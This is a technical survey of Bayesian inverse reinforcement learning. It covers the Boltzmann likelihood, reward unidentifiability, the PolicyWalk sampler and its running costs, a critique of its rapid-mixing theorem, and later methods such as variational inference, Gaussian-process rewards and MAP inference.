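# Scaling Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to large or unknown environments

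## Inferring a reward as a probability distribution

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a reward, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem for machine learning in 1998, though control theorists had worked on a closely related one since a 1964 paper by Kalman. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists current applications including robot navigation, automated driving and route finding in Google Maps.

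Those large applications generally use a single best guess at the reward. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping a probability distribution over rewards instead. The learner starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the rewards it considers possible, and updates it using an expert's demonstrations. The approach is appealing partly because of AI safety. Russell has argued that a beneficial machine should begin uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning (Bayesian IRL) is one way to implement this idea.

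Inferring a probability distribution over rewards takes a lot of computation. The original method suits small environments whose dynamics the learner fully knows, and much of the later research tries to lift those two restrictions. Success can mean several things that are easy to confuse. For example, a method can run on a large problem and produce a policy that performs well, but still assign badly wrong probabilities to the possible rewards.

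### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the current state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery gives a reward of −3 because a person then has to rescue the robot. Searching brings in the most cans but drains the battery, so the action with the best immediate reward may be a poor one overall.

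A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted total from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. The optimal Q-value, written Q\*, assumes the best possible policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

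$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The equation splits the value of an action into its immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose that a full battery is worth 10 to the robot from then on, and that γ is 0.9. Recharging gives no immediate reward, so its Q-value at low charge is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

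*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives a similar equation for a fixed policy, with the maximum replaced by an average over the actions the policy takes. The values are then a linear function of the rewards, and in a small problem, solving one set of linear equations gives them all. With the maximum, Q\* appears on both sides of a nonlinear equation, and finding it is itself a planning problem.

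### Many rewards, one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning uses an expert's behaviour and, in the basic version, the dynamics of the environment to infer which reward function R the expert was maximising. Some researchers want the reward itself, for instance to understand what motivates mice in a maze. Others want an apprentice policy, which is a policy for the learner that performs well under the expert's reward function.

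Many different rewards can explain the same observed behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which actions are best. And the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a small problem in which the expert's preferred action leads at random to one of three states, so a high reward at any of the three would explain the choice.

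An expert who sometimes errs reveals somewhat more about the reward than a perfect one, because the frequency of the errors indicates how much is at stake. Even with unlimited data, however, the reward remains highly ambiguous, because potential shaping can change it without changing the expert's behaviour. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The amount added for arriving in a state cancels against the amount subtracted for leaving it one step later, so only −Φ of the starting state remains over a whole trajectory. Every action's Q-value in state s therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between actions, and so the behaviour, unchanged.

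Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this is nearly all of the ambiguity for an expert who favours better actions exponentially, as defined in the next part. Complete knowledge of such an expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave the expected reward of every state and action the same.

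Counting unknowns also shows that behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an expert whose objective includes a bonus for randomness, in an environment with n states and k actions per state. The reward consists of n × k numbers, but the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) because the action probabilities in each state sum to one, so n numbers remain free. With 100 states and 4 actions, the policy provides 300 constraints on 400 unknowns, however long one observes the expert.

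All the rewards in such a family share the same optimal policies, so a learner that only needs to act well in the same environment can use any of them. If the environment changes, the shaping terms may no longer cancel, because they have to match the states the actions lead to. A reward learned under one set of dynamics can therefore make the wrong actions optimal under another. Cao and colleagues also show that observing the same expert under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. Real datasets rarely include such observations. They are also finite, which adds sampling uncertainty to the ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove.

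### Bayes' rule and the Boltzmann likelihood

One response to the ambiguity is to add a tie-breaking rule and return one reward. The Bayesian response is to keep all the candidates and weight them. Writing D for the demonstrations, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(R \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid R)\, p(R)}{p(D)}$$

The prior p(R) expresses what the learner believes about the reward before seeing any data. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no initial preference among rewards, and a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states probably have negligible reward. For problems with a few goal states, they propose a Beta distribution, which concentrates probability at high and low reward values. The choice of prior still matters after the learner sees data, because rewards that predict the same behaviour have equal likelihood and therefore keep the same relative probabilities in the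 posterior.

The likelihood p(D | R) needs a model of how the expert acts when the reward is R. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Boltzmann likelihood:

$$p(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q^*(s,a')\big)}$$

Each factor is the probability of one observed action, and Q\* is the optimal Q-value under the candidate reward R. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows the expert's behavior approaches optimal. Most papers treat β as known. The sum in the denominator, over all actions available in the state, makes the probabilities add up to one. It depends on the candidate reward, so an algorithm that compares rewards has to compute it. The probability of a recorded trajectory also includes factors for the dynamics, but when the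 learner treats the dynamics as fixed, these factors are the same for every reward and cancel.

The exponential form is used for convenience, and people do not follow it exactly. Skalse and colleagues point out that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. A posterior computed correctly with Bayes' rule can still be misleading if the model of the expert is wrong.

In a small example, an expert faces one state with two actions, and the learner considers two candidate rewards. The actions have Q-values (1, 0) under reward A and (0, 1) under reward B. The learner gives A and B equal prior probability and takes β = 1. The expert picks the first action, which has probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73 under A and 0.27 under B. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of A is also 0.73. If the expert picks the first action three times in a row, the likelihoods are 0.73³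 ≈ 0.39 under A and 0.27³ ≈ 0.02 under B, and the posterior probability of A rises to 0.95.

With β = 5, one observation would already have given a probability of 0.99, so a learner who overrates the expert's reliability becomes sure too quickly. A third candidate, C, with Q-values (5, 4), has the same gap between the actions as A. C therefore gives every choice the same probability as A does, and no number of observations will shift the odds between them.

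The example gave the Q-values, but computing them is the hard part. In a real problem, the learner has to solve the Bellman equation to find the Q-values for each candidate reward. There are infinitely many candidates, and each often has a separate number for every state. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the basic method may have to solve this planning problem thousands of times. Papers call this repeated planning the inner loop.

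### Two ways to approximate a posterior

Even when Q-values are easy to compute, the posterior usually has no closed form because its denominator, p(D), is an integral over every possible reward function. Two general techniques work around this problem.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior by a long random walk. In the Metropolis–Hastings version, which *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes, the algorithm starts from a reward R, proposes a move to a nearby R′, and computes the ratio of their posterior probabilities. (The ratio needs a correction factor if some moves are proposed more often than their reverse.) It always accepts the move if R′ is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio. The algorithm never needs p(D), because it cancels in the ratio. In the example with three observations, a walk at A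 would accept a proposed move to B about one time in twenty, while a walk at B would always accept a move to A. In the long run the walk spends 95% of its time at A, which matches A's posterior probability. Given enough steps, the samples come from the true posterior whatever its shape. But successive samples resemble one another, so the walk needs many more of them than independent draws would, as *The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2015) explains. Large jumps are mostly rejected, and small ones barely change the reward. In Bayesian IRL each proposal also requires a planning run, unless the method can avoid it. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's original method, is an MCMC sampler of this kind.

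Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a simple family of distributions, for example a Gaussian for each unknown reward, and the algorithm looks for the member q that lies closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative quantity that is zero only when two distributions agree. Computing it directly would again require p(D). Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, show the standard way out, which is to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead:

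$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid R)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

The first term is the fit to the data, averaged over rewards according to their probability under q. The second subtracts the distance between q and the prior. The ELBO and the divergence from q to the true posterior add up to log p(D), which does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the divergence. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO is a lower bound on log p(D). In the example with three observations, the ELBO reaches its maximum of −1.58 when q gives A a probability of 0.95, which is the exact posterior. Putting all the probability on A scores −1.63, because the added distance from the prior outweighs the gain in fit. An even split scores −2.44.

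That exact match is possible only because the family of two-point distributions contains the true answer. If the family does not contain it, the method returns the nearest member, and more computation cannot improve on it. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference tends to be faster than MCMC and handles large datasets better, but it lacks MCMC's guarantee of exactness in the limit and generally understates the variance of the posterior. It understates the variance because the divergence grows steeply where q puts probability on rewards that the posterior nearly rules out, but only mildly where q misses rewards that the posterior allows. This is a serious problem for Bayesian IRL because a calibrated 90% credible interval contains the true reward about 90% of the time, and an interval from a distribution that is too narrow will miss it more often.

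### What the posterior is for

The simplest way to use the posterior is to average over it. Ramachandran and Amir define a policy's loss as the gap between its value and the value of the best policy for the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, they look for the policy with the smallest expected loss under the posterior. Their answer is the policy that is optimal for the mean reward. The value of the best policy for each reward does not depend on the learner's choice, so minimizing expected loss means maximizing expected value. By the linearity noted earlier, a fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. They state the theorem for any p-norm of the losses across states. The linearity argument establishes it for each state separately, and hence for the sum, but does not obviously extend to other norms.

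This greatly simplifies the problem, since one planning run on one reward replaces a search over policies against thousands of sampled rewards. It also means that if a learner cares only about average performance in a single environment, the posterior matters only through its mean, so a method with a badly wrong spread could still produce an excellent policy. Getting the spread right therefore has to be justified on other grounds.

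A distribution over rewards lets an agent account for risk. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) contrasts a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern. Both are unsure of the reward, but only the car has reason to be very cautious. To express caution, the paper applies conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) to the returns of one policy under the different rewards in the posterior. For a level α, typically 0.9 or more, value-at-risk is the return at the boundary of the worst 1 − α share of these outcomes, and CVaR is the average return within that share.

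Suppose one route returns 10 under rewards with total probability 0.95 and −100 under the rest, while another returns 3 under all of them. The first route has the better mean, 4.5 against 3. Its value-at-risk at α = 0.95 is 10, because that measure leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes. Its CVaR, the average over that 5%, is −100, so a learner that maximises CVaR takes the second route. (Some papers label CVaR by the size of the tail, so that a 0.1-CVaR averages over the worst 10%.) Brown and colleagues argue that planning for the single worst reward, though simpler, leads to absurd caution, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway. They therefore maximise a weighted mix of the mean and the CVaR, which requires a posterior with reliable tails.

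The spread also helps the learner decide which demonstrations to request, which matters because an expert's time is scarce. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid of squares, some of them mud, water or lava, whose rewards the learner does not know. For each possible starting square, the learner computes how much a demonstration from there would reduce its uncertainty on average, and it requests the most informative one. An earlier heuristic instead requests demonstrations from wherever the expert's actions are hardest to predict. It can keep choosing a "jail" square that no action can leave forever, because all actions there are equally good, so the expert's choice is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing about the rewards.

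Which data are informative also depends on the goal. Once the learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, more data about the exact rewards there may help a scientist who wants to understand the expert, but would not change the apprentice policy. For policies, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues aim to guarantee that, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's expected return is within ε of the best achievable. Their theory assumes a finite problem and known dynamics.

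### Four levels of access to the environment

The Bellman equation contains an average over next states, and methods differ in what they need in order to compute it.

| Access | What the learner has | How it can treat the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | The probability of every next state, for every state and action | Average exactly, if the states are few enough to list |
| Simulator | A program that returns sampled next states for actions the learner tries | Average over samples, as many as it can afford |
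| Auxiliary transitions | A fixed log of states, actions and next states from some source other than the expert's demonstrations | Use the recorded next state, often just one per entry |
| Demonstrations only | The expert's own trajectories | Use the recorded next state, along the expert's path alone |

Researchers also call the demonstrations-only setting strictly batch. Hospital records are an example, since researchers cannot go back and try a different drug on a past patient. Auxiliary transitions can come from a random policy, a mediocre operator or the apprentice's own policy. Running the apprentice's policy requires a simulator or the real environment, so a method that depends on such runs is not fully offline. Bajgar and colleagues, whose 2026 method accepts both demonstrations and auxiliary transitions, recommend adding auxiliary data where possible, because uncertainty estimates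 are most useful in the parts of the environment that the expert never visited.

Access to the environment also limits what a learner can do with the posterior. Planning for the mean reward, which Ramachandran and Amir's theorem justifies, requires the dynamics or a simulator. A learner with only demonstrations may have an estimate of the mean reward but still need another way to find a policy.

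## The original sampling algorithm and what it costs

Ramachandran and Amir designed PolicyWalk for a learner that can list every state and knows the exact dynamics. They made the reward depend only on the state, because demonstrations usually carry little information about individual actions and extra unknowns make overfitting more likely. In a problem with N states, a candidate reward is a list of N numbers, each between −Rmax and Rmax. The sampler has to explore the space of all such lists. Its total running time is the time per step times the number of steps, and both grow with N.

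### How PolicyWalk takes a step

PolicyWalk lays a grid with spacing δ over the space of rewards and walks from one grid point to the next:

1. Start at a random grid point R and find its best policy π by policy iteration. Policy iteration computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until no state switches.
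2. Propose a neighbouring grid point R′. Frieze and Kannan (1999), in *Log-Sobolev Inequalities and Sampling from Log-Concave Distributions*, describe the standard way to do this, which is to pick one coordinate at random (here, the reward of one state) and raise or lower it by δ.
3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward R′, for every state and action.
4. Check whether any action now has a higher Q-value than the one π chooses in the same state. If so, repair the policy by running policy iteration again, starting from π. If not, keep π.
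5. Accept or reject R′ by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, using the ratio of its posterior probability to that of R. Then return to step 2.

The published pseudocode returns the reward at which the walk stops. To estimate the posterior mean, one records the rewards along the way and averages them.

In an example with two rooms, A and B, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other room, and γ is 0.9. The current reward is 0 in A and 1 in B, so the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Under this policy, the value of A is R(A) + 9R(B) = 9 and the value of B is 10R(B) = 10. The walk then proposes raising R(A) to 0.1. The same formulas give the new values, 9.1 and 10, without any planning. Staying in A would be worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.29, less than the 9.1 from moving, and leaving B is still worse than staying there, so the policy is still the best one. If the expert's only recorded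 action is a move from A to B and β is 1, the probability of that action falls from 0.71 to 0.69. With a uniform prior, the walk therefore accepts the proposal with probability 0.97.

The policy stays optimal until R(A) exceeds R(B). At R(A) = 1.1, the value of staying in A, calculated from the old policy's values, is 10.19, compared with 10.1 for moving, and one round of policy iteration switches the action in both rooms. A walk that climbs from R(A) = 0 to 1.1 in steps of 0.1 therefore updates the policy once in eleven steps.

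### Why keeping the old policy saves work

Computing a policy's values from scratch means solving N linear equations, which takes on the order of N³ operations by standard elimination. The solution has the form V = MR, where the matrix M depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. (In the example, the formulas for A and B are the two rows of M.) The sampler can therefore reuse M while the policy stays the same. Changing one state's reward by δ adds δ times that state's column of M to the values.

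When the policy does change, it usually changes only slightly, because the reward is almost the same as before. Policy iteration can therefore start from the old policy and finish in a few rounds, whereas an ordinary grid walk would have to plan from scratch at every point.

These savings don't reduce accuracy. A policy is optimal if no single action in any state improves on it, so the test in step 4 is exact and the sampler never keeps an outdated policy. But the test has to cover every action in every state.

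### When planning means training a network

When a problem has too many states to list, a neural network usually replaces the table of Q-values. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, learns to predict the value of each action from an input such as a screen image. PolicyWalk's shortcuts don't work in this setting. There is no matrix M for updating the network's predictions when the reward changes, and the sampler can't confirm that the old policy is still optimal because it can't check every state for a better action.

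One could still start each training run from the previous network, but Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, rejected this because nothing guarantees that it speeds up learning. They identify learning the optimal Q-values as the main bottleneck of Bayesian IRL, since it can take hours or even days for a single reward in complex visual tasks. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also say that training a DQN takes hours per reward.

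Suppose training takes two hours per reward and the sampler takes 5,000 steps. Training alone would take 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 steps in 2024 on two simple control tasks, with a newer sampler called ValueWalk that avoids planning. A rejected proposal takes as long as an accepted one, because the sampler has to compute the proposal's Q-values before it can reject it. The steps of one walk also have to run in order, since each proposal starts from the result of the last. Even with one-minute training runs, 5,000 steps would take three and a half days. PolicyWalk would need far more steps than that, because it moves through the space of rewards very slowly.

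### Seconds per effective sample

PolicyWalk changes the reward of one of the N states by δ at each step, so successive reward functions are nearly identical. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and δ is 0.1, a state's reward may have to move up to 20 grid steps to cross its range. The distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of the number of moves, so the crossing takes around 400 moves. With 100 states, only about one step in a hundred changes a given state's reward, so the crossing takes about 40,000 steps even if the algorithm accepts every proposal.

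To compare samplers fairly, researchers use the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would estimate the mean with the same precision. If the correlation between samples k steps apart is ρ^k, n samples are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.99, a million samples are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones.

Bajgar and colleagues timed PolicyWalk on small gridworlds. In the smallest, which has nine squares, the agent starts in one corner, earns 10 for reaching another, and loses 30 for entering an unsafe square between them. The learner sees 50 steps of demonstration. They also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that follows the gradient of the posterior. HMC treats the current reward as a ball rolling over a landscape where probable rewards are at the low points. The slope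 steers the ball, so it can travel far and still end at a probable reward. The gradient is easy to compute because the Q-values are linear in the reward while the policy stays fixed.

| States | PolicyWalk (seconds per effective sample) | PolicyWalk with HMC (seconds per effective sample) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 9.00 | 4.18 |
| 144 | 246.43 | 18.44 |

Each row has four times as many states as the one before. PolicyWalk's time grows by a factor of 10 and then 27, while the HMC version's grows by about 5 and then 4. On the largest grid, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days and the HMC version about five hours. If PolicyWalk's time grew by a factor of 27 again on a grid of 576 states, a single effective sample would take nearly two hours, although three measurements are too few for a reliable extrapolation. Both versions still plan for each candidate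 reward, so much of the gap presumably comes from the number of steps each needs. On the nine-square grid, Bajgar and colleagues collected a million samples with PolicyWalk but only 1,000 with HMC, because PolicyWalk's samples were much more correlated.

PolicyWalk is slow, but it reaches the right answer on a small problem. On the nine-square grid, its samples did not differ significantly from ValueWalk's for any of the nine rewards. Ramachandran and Amir had earlier compared sampled rewards in a 16-state problem with rewards that had produced the observed behaviour, and the two sets looked alike when plotted.

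Ramachandran and Amir's main experiments used much larger random problems, with up to 1,000 states, but they report no running times for these. PolicyWalk recovered rewards closer to the truth, and better policies, than an earlier non-Bayesian algorithm by Ng and Russell. The simulated experts were deliberately imperfect, which suits a method that allows for the expert's mistakes. One had not finished learning, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The comparison also tests only the estimated reward and the resulting policy. Ramachandran and Amir checked the whole distribution only on small problems, and a walk too short to estimate the spread accurately may still give a usable mean.

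PolicyWalk is still used when the problem is small enough. In their 2025 work on choosing demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues ran it with HMC in one test environment, restarting the sampling whenever a new demonstration arrived. They kept only every other sample to reduce the correlation between samples.

Adding more processors helps only to a degree. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) presents an MCMC sampler for demonstrations from several experts with different goals. The sampler sorts the demonstrations into groups and infers a reward for each group. It evaluates each candidate reward by running 100 rounds of value updates over the whole environment, which take up most of the running time. On a 10 × 10 grid with two kinds of expert, 500 passes took 134 seconds and sorted the demonstrations perfectly.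 This time isn't comparable with the seconds per effective sample above, because passes are correlated and each reward here has only 16 unknown weights instead of one number per state.

Katupilla and Lakshminath then divided the demonstrations among several parallel processes. Eight processes cut a run of 100 passes from 41 seconds to 8.6, a 4.79-fold speed-up, but 16 were slower than eight. The sorting also got worse, scoring 0.80 with one process and 0.14 with eight, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Each process had adjusted its own copy of the rewards, and the program then treated the slightly different copies as different experts. Katupilla and Lakshminath regard this as a fixable flaw in how the program merges results and suggest having one process update all the rewards.

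### The rapid-mixing theorem

According to a theorem by Ramachandran and Amir, PolicyWalk mixes rapidly if the prior is uniform and Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This means that the number of steps it needs to come within ε of the target distribution grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bound is on the order of N² log(1/ε) steps, any of which may include a planning run.

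The proof uses a lemma by Applegate and Kannan. Let f be the logarithm of the density, defined on an n-dimensional cube whose sides run from −d to d. A constant a limits how steeply f can change, and a constant b limits how far f can dip below the straight line between two of its points:

$$f(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \;\ge\; \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda) f(y) - b \qquad \text{for all } 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

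A grid walk then needs a number of steps of order

$$n^2 d^2 a^2 e^{2b} \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

When b is zero, the density is log-concave, meaning roughly that it has one hill and no valleys, and Frieze and Kannan proved tighter bounds for that case. A positive b allows valleys, which a walk that takes small steps has to cross to get from one hill to another. The density at the bottom of a valley of depth b is lower by a factor of e^b, which is why b appears in an exponential.

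To find b for PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir take f(R) to be β times the sum of the optimal Q-values of the expert's recorded actions. They compare it with the same sum for an arbitrary fixed policy. That second sum is linear in the reward, so it never dips, and it never exceeds f because no policy beats the optimal one. The discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so every Q-value lies between −Rmax/(1 − γ) and Rmax/(1 − γ). With N terms in each sum, the two functions differ by at most

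$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

and f can't dip further than this below a straight line. If Rmax shrinks as 1/N, then b and its exponential stay constant. The dimension n is N, the steepness a is of order N and the half-width d is of order 1/N, so n²d²a² is of order N².

Ramachandran and Amir write that the condition on Rmax "is not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. Their paper doesn't check this numerically, but the formula for b can be used to do so. For N = 100, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and Rmax = 1, b is 2,000 and the exponential factor in the bound is e^4000. Reducing Rmax to 0.01 lowers b to 20 and the factor to e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. This is still too large to be a useful guarantee in practice, although the factor no longer grows with N if Rmax shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

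The smaller rewards also lower the expert's assumed reliability. All Q-values now lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so with β still at 1, the odds of one action over another can't exceed e^0.2, and the better of two actions has a probability of at most 0.55. The learner would treat a skilled expert's demonstrations as nearly random and learn little from them. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and the Q-values, so restoring the expert's original reliability requires β = 100, which returns b to 2,000. If β stays at 1, the mean reward comes from a different posterior, and its optimal policy may differ even before any rescaling.

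The proof has another gap, which is easier to close. It drops the normalising sum from the Boltzmann likelihood as if that sum were constant, although it depends on the reward. The remaining expression makes little sense as a posterior because, under a uniform prior, it is highest when every state has the reward Rmax, whatever the expert did. The paper doesn't discuss this, but a short calculation shows that the theorem still holds with the sum restored. The scaled difference β(Q − Q′) between two actions is at most g = 2βRmax/(1 − γ) in size, so the log-probability of one recorded action varies by at most 2g across all rewards. A function can't dip by more than its full range, so b at most doubles.

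The proof also uses N, the number of states, where it should use the number of recorded actions. If the example above had 1,000 recorded actions instead of 100, the original formula would give b = 20,000. More data therefore weakens the guarantee unless Rmax shrinks further.

None of this proves that PolicyWalk mixes slowly, because an upper bound can be far above the truth. In the nine-square gridworld, there were 50 recorded steps, β was 3 and one square had a reward of −30. The formula gives b of at least 2 × 3 × 50 × 30 = 9,000, whatever the discount factor, yet a million steps gave accurate samples. (The theorem doesn't strictly apply, since that experiment used a normal prior.)

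In practice, users have to judge convergence from the samples. A common check is to run several walks and compare the variation between them with the variation within each. This check can fail if the posterior has several separate peaks and every walk misses the same peak. Ramachandran and Amir say that posteriors in inverse reinforcement learning typically have more than one peak.

### Three objections, and one partial answer

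Chan and van der Schaar, citing Brown and Niekum, argue that PolicyWalk and its early successors are impractical in large or unknown environments because they assume the reward is a linear combination of state features, need a finite number of states, and have to solve the inner loop. Brown and Niekum's *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) describes Bayesian IRL as typically confined to low-dimensional problems, often with a few hand-crafted features.

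The objection about linear rewards applies more to later practice than to PolicyWalk itself. The original algorithm gives every state its own reward, so in a finite problem it can represent any reward that depends on the state. But the number of unknowns grows with the number of states, and a demonstration in one state gives no direct information about the reward of a similar state elsewhere. Ramachandran and Amir addressed this with a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. In simulated adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure, this prior recovered the rewards better than priors that treat each state separately. Another solution is to define the reward as a weighted sum of features. With 16 features, the sampler has to find only 16 weights, however many states there are, but it can then represent only rewards of that form.

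*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called a kernel determines how closely the rewards of two states should agree, given how similar their features are. The main test environment is a grid scattered with coloured objects. A square has a positive reward if it is near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, a negative reward if it is near colour 1 alone, and no reward otherwise.

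A linear reward can't express this rule. With one feature for being near each colour, the weight for colour 1 must be −1 to give squares near only that colour a reward of −1. The weight for colour 2 must then be 2 to give squares near both colours a reward of 1, but this gives squares near only colour 2 a reward of 2 instead of 0. The Gaussian process can represent the interaction between the features. On a 32 × 32 grid with at least 16 example paths, planning with the learned rewards worked as well as planning with the true one.

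The slowest step in the Gaussian process method is inverting a matrix with an entry for every pair of states, which it does at each iteration. Inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's width, so doubling the number of states makes it take eight times as long. Levine and colleagues shorten this step by building the matrix from a smaller set of states, called inducing points, and inferring the rewards of the other states from those. They use all the states on the example paths and some others chosen at random. With 100 inducing points instead of the grid's 1,024 states, inversion would take about a thousandth of the time.

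This method addresses the objection about linearity, but it still needs known dynamics and keeps the inner loop, recomputing state values whenever the candidate reward changes. It also returns only the most likely reward at each inducing point, not the full posterior that is the goal of Bayesian IRL.

Chan and van der Schaar point out that the mixing theorem doesn't cover infinite state spaces and that its bound grows with the square of the number of states. Quadratic growth might be tolerable by itself, and the theorem's exponential factor is a more serious weakness. The practical obstacle is that PolicyWalk has to store a reward for every state and check every state for better actions. Rounding continuous measurements to a few levels makes the number of states finite but still large, since six measurements with ten levels each give a million states.

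Chan and van der Schaar consider the inner loop the most important of the three problems. It is already a problem in environments far too small to need a neural network, because exact planning also scales poorly, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes in its discussion of PolicyWalk. Later researchers have reduced the number of planning runs, changed the likelihood so that it needs no Q-values, or sampled Q-values directly. Sampling would still require a lot of computation even if planning required none. Bajgar and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that MCMC methods, including their own ValueWalk, which has no inner loop, still struggle beyond small environments.

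## Cheaper likelihoods and fewer planning runs

One way to reduce PolicyWalk's computation is to shorten the walk while still planning during it. Other methods plan for a few rewards in advance, or replace the Boltzmann likelihood with one that contains no Q-values.

### Searching for the most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give up the distribution and look only for its highest point, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward:

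$$R_{\mathrm{MAP}} = \arg\max_R \big[\log p(D \mid R) + \log p(R)\big]$$

Climbing to a peak of the posterior takes far fewer steps than sampling, which has to visit every region in proportion to its probability. The climb uses the gradient of the posterior, as HMC does. If the posterior has several peaks, the climb may end on a lower one.

Each policy is optimal for a region of rewards bounded by linear inequalities. The method plans for its starting reward and stores the resulting policy with its inequalities. After each step of the search, it checks whether the new reward falls in any stored region and plans again only if it doesn't. PolicyWalk checks only its current policy. Storing old results made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The method needs the environment's dynamics throughout.

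Choi and Kim also argue that the posterior mode is a better estimate than the posterior mean that Ramachandran and Amir recommend. In their example, five states form a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always leads to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the expert always tries to go right. The learner knows the three middle rewards. Its prior for each end is a Gaussian with variance 1, centred on the true value and cut off at 0 and 1. The best policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's, but the best policy for the mean reward stays at the left end once it is there.

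This doesn't contradict Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, which concerns the average loss over all rewards in the posterior, while the example has a single true reward. The prior also helps the mode. Truncating the prior leaves its peaks at 0.1 and 1 but moves its means to about 0.47 and 0.54, so before any data arrive, the mode is exactly right, while the mean makes the two ends look almost equally good. But under a uniform prior, the mode still gave the right policy, and the policy from the mean was wrong in two states.

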